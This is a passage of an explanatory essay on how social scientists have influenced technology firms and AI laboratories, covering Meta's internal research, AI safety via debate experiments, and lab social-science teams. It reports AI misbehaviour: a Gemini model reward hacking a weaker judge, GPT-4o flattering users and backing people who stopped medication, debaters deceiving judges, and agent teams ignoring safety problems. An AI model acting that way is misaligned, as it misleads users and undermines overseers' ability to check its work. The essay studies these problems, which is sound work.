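### Soft resistance and AI ethics teams

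Most employees who raise such concerns have no outside partners. In *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), Richmond Wong interviewed a small group of user experience staff at large American technology companies and observed their professional meetups. The staff wanted their employers to take privacy, fairness and other values more seriously. They tried to join discussions where colleagues did not expect them, show other teams the harms, and change company procedures.

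Wong calls this soft resistance because his interviewees usually worked within the company's own way of thinking. For instance, a designer who cares about privacy for its own sake might tell a product manager that customers will abandon an app they don't trust. This argument can work well when the ethical choice is also profitable, but the designer has little left to say if the intrusive version earns more in a test. Project Daisy's supporters were in roughly this position.

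Ali and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, based on interviews with about 25 people, mainly staff responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. Many people in these jobs are engineers, designers or lawyers, so this is only partly evidence about social scientists. Their companies had published ethical principles but had given them little power to apply those principles to products. Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles:

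- Teams worked towards launch dates, and an ethical review threatened to delay them.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, and harm is harder to measure than clicks.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that staff depended on to learn about products and influence them.

Ethics staff relied on product managers' goodwill because the managers could usually ignore their advice. Staff who pressed an objection risked their careers, and people from marginalised groups felt this risk most.

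The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said that Google had fired her.

Twitter is a more encouraging case. In 2020 users complained that its photo-cropping program seemed to favour white faces. Researchers at the company tested the program and found a 4 per cent difference in favour of white people over Black people and an 8 per cent difference in favour of women over men. They concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, and in 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically on phones. The company had other reasons to make the change, because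 the complaints had already embarrassed it and users liked full photographs. Elon Musk laid off nearly all of the researchers' team, led by the political scientist Rumman Chowdhury, soon after buying Twitter in 2022.

### Why written findings became dangerous

Project Daisy illustrates the first two obstacles that Ali and colleagues describe. Two weeks of data were enough to detect a fall in ad clicks, but any benefit to teenagers' mental health might take years to appear. Sattizahn similarly complains about Meta's habit of dividing products into small pieces and judging each by its short-term effect on use. Decisions that each look harmless can then add up to a product that nobody would have chosen.

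The inspectors at Digital Equipment Corporation insisted on written reports without facing the legal risk that such reports carry at Meta. A written report that a Meta product harms children can become evidence that the company knew, so lawyers have a reason to prevent a study or keep its results off a slide. Mosseri testified that after Haugen's leak, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and let fewer people see it.

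Meta's defenders have a point about how outsiders use such research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that one of the company's senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury that people would misinterpret and misrepresent internal studies if Meta released them. The argument over the survey of teenage girls shows why the company worries. If courts and newspapers punish a company for studying a problem, its competitors may conclude that it is safer not to study it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company ignored its internal findings if those findings stay secret.

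### What protected researchers?

The strongest protection was an agreement, made before the results were known, that researchers employed elsewhere could publish them. This protected the academics' right to publish in the election studies, but not their choice of data. Sworn testimony also helped. Fogu described the edited presentation in court while still employed by Meta. Many of the best-known critics, including Lori Andrews of the genome project, spoke out only after leaving. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who testified in Oakland, said it had been "practically impossible" to deliver safety features in the culture Zuckerberg had created, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

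The Oakland settlement adds an outside auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must approve. The auditor can examine Meta's data, internal documents and messages, question its staff, and report directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. This gives internal researchers a reader outside the company who can demand a response, which they lacked in 2020. However, the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the reports will apparently be confidential, so parents and independent scientists are unlikely to see the data.

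## What have AI laboratories asked of social scientists, and what did they do with the answers?

Meta's researchers studied products that millions of people already used, but in February 2019 OpenAI asked social scientists to help earlier, while AI systems were being trained. Its researchers Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* because nobody knew whether people could reliably judge the work of a system that knew more than they did.

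### The case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell began by describing how developers teach an AI system what people want. Nobody can write all of it down as rules, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict those judgements, then train the AI system to give answers this program rates highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT.

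A system trained in this way can learn the mistakes its judges make because of bias, limited knowledge or lack of time. Irving and Askell expected the problem to grow as AI systems took on harder questions, because a system could learn to give answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways".

OpenAI was working on a possible remedy called debate. Two copies of an AI system argue for different answers, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and developers train the system to win. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In one of Irving and Askell's examples, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person can follow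 both points, even though they might not have thought of either.

Irving and Askell thought debate would amplify whatever ability the judge already had. If a judge gave up a bias once someone pointed it out, debate could help her reach better answers than she would alone, but if she welcomed evidence for what she already believed, the debaters would learn to supply it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate worked only above some threshold of ability, and they did not know whether people were above it.

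The language models of 2019 could not argue well enough to settle the question, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing them with two human debaters, one of whom lies, in front of a human judge. They had tried this informally, and in one debate about theoretical computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" lists seven questions for social scientists, including how well untrained people judge debates, whether training helps, and whether groups do better than individuals. It also warns that experiments with human debaters could be falsely reassuring, because if the debaters were bad at lying, honesty would win for a reason that might not apply to an AI.

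### A narrow request

The paper mentioned economics and political science, but the work it described was for people who could design controlled experiments on judgement. OpenAI wanted to know how to make a training method work, not whether to build the system, so the paper offered little to an ethnographer like Suchman or to a sociologist who wanted to study how OpenAI decided what to release.

Alongside *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists full time, and its researchers helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Few jobs followed. A cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking for a way to contribute later complained in a forum post that people took the title too broadly. The scientist estimated that such jobs came up zero to two times a year, and only for people with doctorates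 in quantitative fields who could also program. One applicant to DeepMind had reported that early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

### Liars who would not be pinned down

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Of the four main researchers, Long Ouyang had a doctorate in psychology and the others came from computer science.

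The team first planned to show transcripts of debates to large numbers of online workers and compare the results statistically. But the debates failed even with clever, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

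The debate questions were physics puzzles. One asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) To stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject, the team made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording and claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

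The next remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of her opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy would not know what the opponent had said since and so might contradict it. Developers can copy an AI system this way. For people, the team suggested using pairs of debaters who were not allowed to confer. One unsolved problem was that a liar could present an argument so large that the honest debater knew it contained a mistake but could not find it.

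Of all the work that followed from the 2019 proposal, these experiments had the clearest effect. They led to several changes in the rules of debate and left theorists an unsolved problem to work on. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes a newer form of debate from 2025 designed to avoid that problem. The experiments did change a decision, but as with the Lancaster team's air traffic display, the decision concerned a research design, and nobody had to give up a product.

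### How well do people judge debates?

Universities then ran larger experiments, many of them based on long science fiction stories. In these, the judge chooses between two answers to a question about a story that the debaters have read.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some also saw quotations from it, and others saw quotations and an argument for each possible answer. The quotations improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. The arguments still made no significant difference to accuracy.

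Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result by keeping the story from the judge. Their 19 participants, mostly student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotations, amounting to about 2 per cent of the story per round. The judge gave a probability for each answer, decided when to stop, and received the score

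score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability she gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who stops at once with 80 per cent on the correct answer scores −0.32. If one more round would raise that to 90 per cent, her score would be −0.20, so the round is worth its cost. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages endless debates.

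Michael and colleagues found that judges did ten percentage points better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The single adviser could reveal as much of the story as two debaters together, so the advantage did not come simply from seeing more quotations. But in a smaller test with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

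Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported stronger results with AI debaters. Again, only the debaters had access to the story. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one.

That condition matters because an AI system that knows more than its judge cannot always prove its point with a quotation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore used questions about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, much as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had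 compared people with different views of COVID-19. The judges answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

| Experiment | Debaters | Correct without debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 74.8% (story and quotations) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly students | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
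| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI models | 60% (question only) | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 41.3% (same judges, beforehand) | 57.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the judges and the alternatives to debate differed. In the last row, even after a 16-point gain, the judges may have done no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, which would give the score after debate a margin of error of about ten points either way. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but these judges were far from OpenAI's target of 90 per cent.

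Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges, the subject of the last of Irving and Askell's seven questions. When they weighted some judges' votes more heavily than others', accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Irving and Askell had warned that voting can worsen bad judgement as well as improve good judgement. The majority vote of seven independent judges is right about 66 per cent of the time if each judge is right 57.6 per cent of the time, but only about 32 per cent if each is right 41.3 per cent of the time.

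Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could change judges' verdicts. AI debaters argued over who had committed the crime in four detective stories, and in some debates one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a repeated first impression. The evidence stayed the same, except that the longer arguments contained one more reason. Across 369 judges, these tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

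The experiment shows that training a system to win debates would reward such tricks. It doesn't show that liars have an advantage, because the tricks helped both true and false accusations. The size of the effect is less certain, since Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and none of the four had a statistically significant effect on its own.

Most of the people who ran these experiments work in computer science or language technology, although some teams included psychologists or neuroscientists. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, came closer to what OpenAI had asked for. Gabriel Recchia, a cognitive scientist, led two studies of people checking answers from an AI that was usually but not always right. The team found it hard to give them help that improved their judgement.

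### Did any training method change?

Google DeepMind has trained a model through debate, but without human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini to solve mathematics problems, while a weaker version judged whether each solution was right. In ordinary training, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), and its scores rose while its solutions got worse.

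When a second copy of the model criticised each solution first, the judge was much harder to fool. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in ordinary training and 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two methods. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the engineers limited it to 150 words.

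Irving and Askell had asked whether people were good enough as judges. Kenton and colleagues found a way to train without any human judgments. Experiments on human judges may be a poor guide to this kind of training, because AI judges respond to debate differently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though chance could explain the fall.

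Developers also have reason to prefer AI judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a shift from human to AI feedback and warns that it makes human correction less reliable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that no leading laboratory has been documented using debate or a similar method in production. A laboratory could be doing so in secret, but it would have good reason to advertise a new safety method.

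One psychologist from the 2019 team did change how laboratories train models. Ouyang, working as a member of a machine learning team, led the work on InstructGPT, the 2022 system that became the basis for ChatGPT. OpenAI used people's ratings to train it to follow instructions. This method, RLHF, already existed, and it is unclear how much Ouyang's training in psychology contributed to the work.

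Irving kept working on both halves of the problem after he left OpenAI for DeepMind and later became AISI's chief scientist. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes his attempt to design debates that give the right result even if people get a certain fraction of questions wrong. Someone then has to measure that fraction. A reader objected that this would be impossible for questions whose answers nobody knows, and those are the questions for which developers most need debate.

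In 2026 Irving was still making much the same case as in 2019. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which he co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, calls the human judgements behind AI training "strikingly under-examined". Voudouris works at AISI, which funds this kind of research, so he has an interest in the claim. But the claim has support in AISI's research agenda, where the institute still lists most of the 2019 questions as open and notes that recent human experiments have not tested cross-examination.

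### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 millions of people saw that a model trained on human approval can become too agreeable. On the 25th OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users were soon posting examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

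*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an explanation that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Part of the training had rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like to hear that they are right. The risk was already known, because researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

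OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The model had done well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers studying problems such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

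OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote, as quoted in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers' impressions, which he called "vibe checks". The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that OpenAI weighed something like hundreds of signals before a release and that relying on impressions feels risky.

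Experts' hunches are often wrong, as Microsoft's A/B tests had shown. But the GPT-4o testers had noticed something that did not appear in the numbers, because nobody had built a test for it. A week of follow-up interviews with users might have found the problem.

The episode is only indirectly about social scientists. OpenAI described its testers as experienced model designers, and some of them had worried more about the model's tone than about flattery. But the episode does show a company giving more weight to an A/B test than to a qualitative warning, and then admitting the mistake.

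OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to build sycophancy tests into its launch process and to let volunteers try some models early. It acted on at least the testing promise, reporting results of a sycophancy test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. A rule that can stop a release belongs at the top of the five-level scale, but OpenAI adopted this one because of public embarrassment, and the company still decides when to apply it.

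### Who does social science at the laboratories now?

Anthropic has a societal impacts team under Deep Ganguli, who trained in computational neuroscience. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. It studies how people use Claude, partly with a tool called Clio that summarises large numbers of conversations without showing them to staff. Clio has helped Anthropic find accounts that were breaking its rules, which affects enforcement more than training.

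The team also contributed to the best-documented case of social research changing a model's training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles it used in training. Because the principle was new and its source is known, this is good evidence that the research changed a detail of the training. It was one principle among dozens, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic opposed it.

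Askell has had much more influence on Claude. She moved to Anthropic, where she leads work on Claude's character, and was the main author of the company's long statement of values, published in January 2026. But she is a philosopher who writes some of the material Claude is trained on, while the social scientists she called for in 2019 were meant to test how well people judge.

OpenAI employs economists who study how people use ChatGPT and how AI affects jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo that a company that puts AI into the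 world should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. There seems to be no published case in which the economists' findings changed how OpenAI trained or released a model.

Outside clinicians are a stronger case because they clearly affected training, though many were not social scientists. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress by writing ideal answers and rating the system's replies. By OpenAI's own measure, unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI had another strong motive to improve them, because the parents of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company that August.

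How freely an employee can object is disputed. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three deny this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the three said they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

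Google DeepMind has run some of the experiments that the 2019 paper asked for. A group that included the psychologist Sophie Bridgers studied how AI could help people check facts in another system's answers. People checked facts better with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict and explanation. They judged more sensibly when it showed only the evidence it had found. An engineer could remove the verdict from the raters' screen in an afternoon, but DeepMind has not said publicly whether it did so for the people who rate Gemini's answers.

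AISI probably has the strongest group of social scientists working directly on these questions. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is one of its research directors, and Voudouris is a cognitive scientist on its alignment team. AISI took part in a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which the methods that made AI models more politically persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The UK government has offered grants of up to £1 million for alignment research in fields including cognitive science.

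AISI tests models for the laboratories but cannot stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they fixed weaknesses its security testers found. There is no similar public record of laboratories acting on its research on people. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that their field has had "a limited role" in shaping advanced AI systems. They had some reason to stress the gap because they were trying to recruit colleagues, but the statement is still unflattering to their own field.

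Irving has since launched an alignment research organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Social psychology may be more useful to engineers when it explains how AI systems behave in groups. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of another participant apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, because each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

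Developers now often assign a task to several AI agents, and these teams can act less safely than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why, using software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked for problems less often than agents working alone, and were more likely to ignore the problems they found or leave them to others.

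Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Teams behaved more safely when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the others to follow. These remedies resemble the standard emergency advice to point at one person in the crowd and tell her to call an ambulance.

An AI agent may overlook a problem because its instructions never assigned it the task, without having anything like a bystander's sense that somebody else will help. Naming a safety lead could work in either case, so its success doesn't prove the psychological explanation. The study appeared on 13 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether laboratories will adopt its advice. Doing so would take little work, because naming a safety lead requires a line in the agents' instructions and no retraining.
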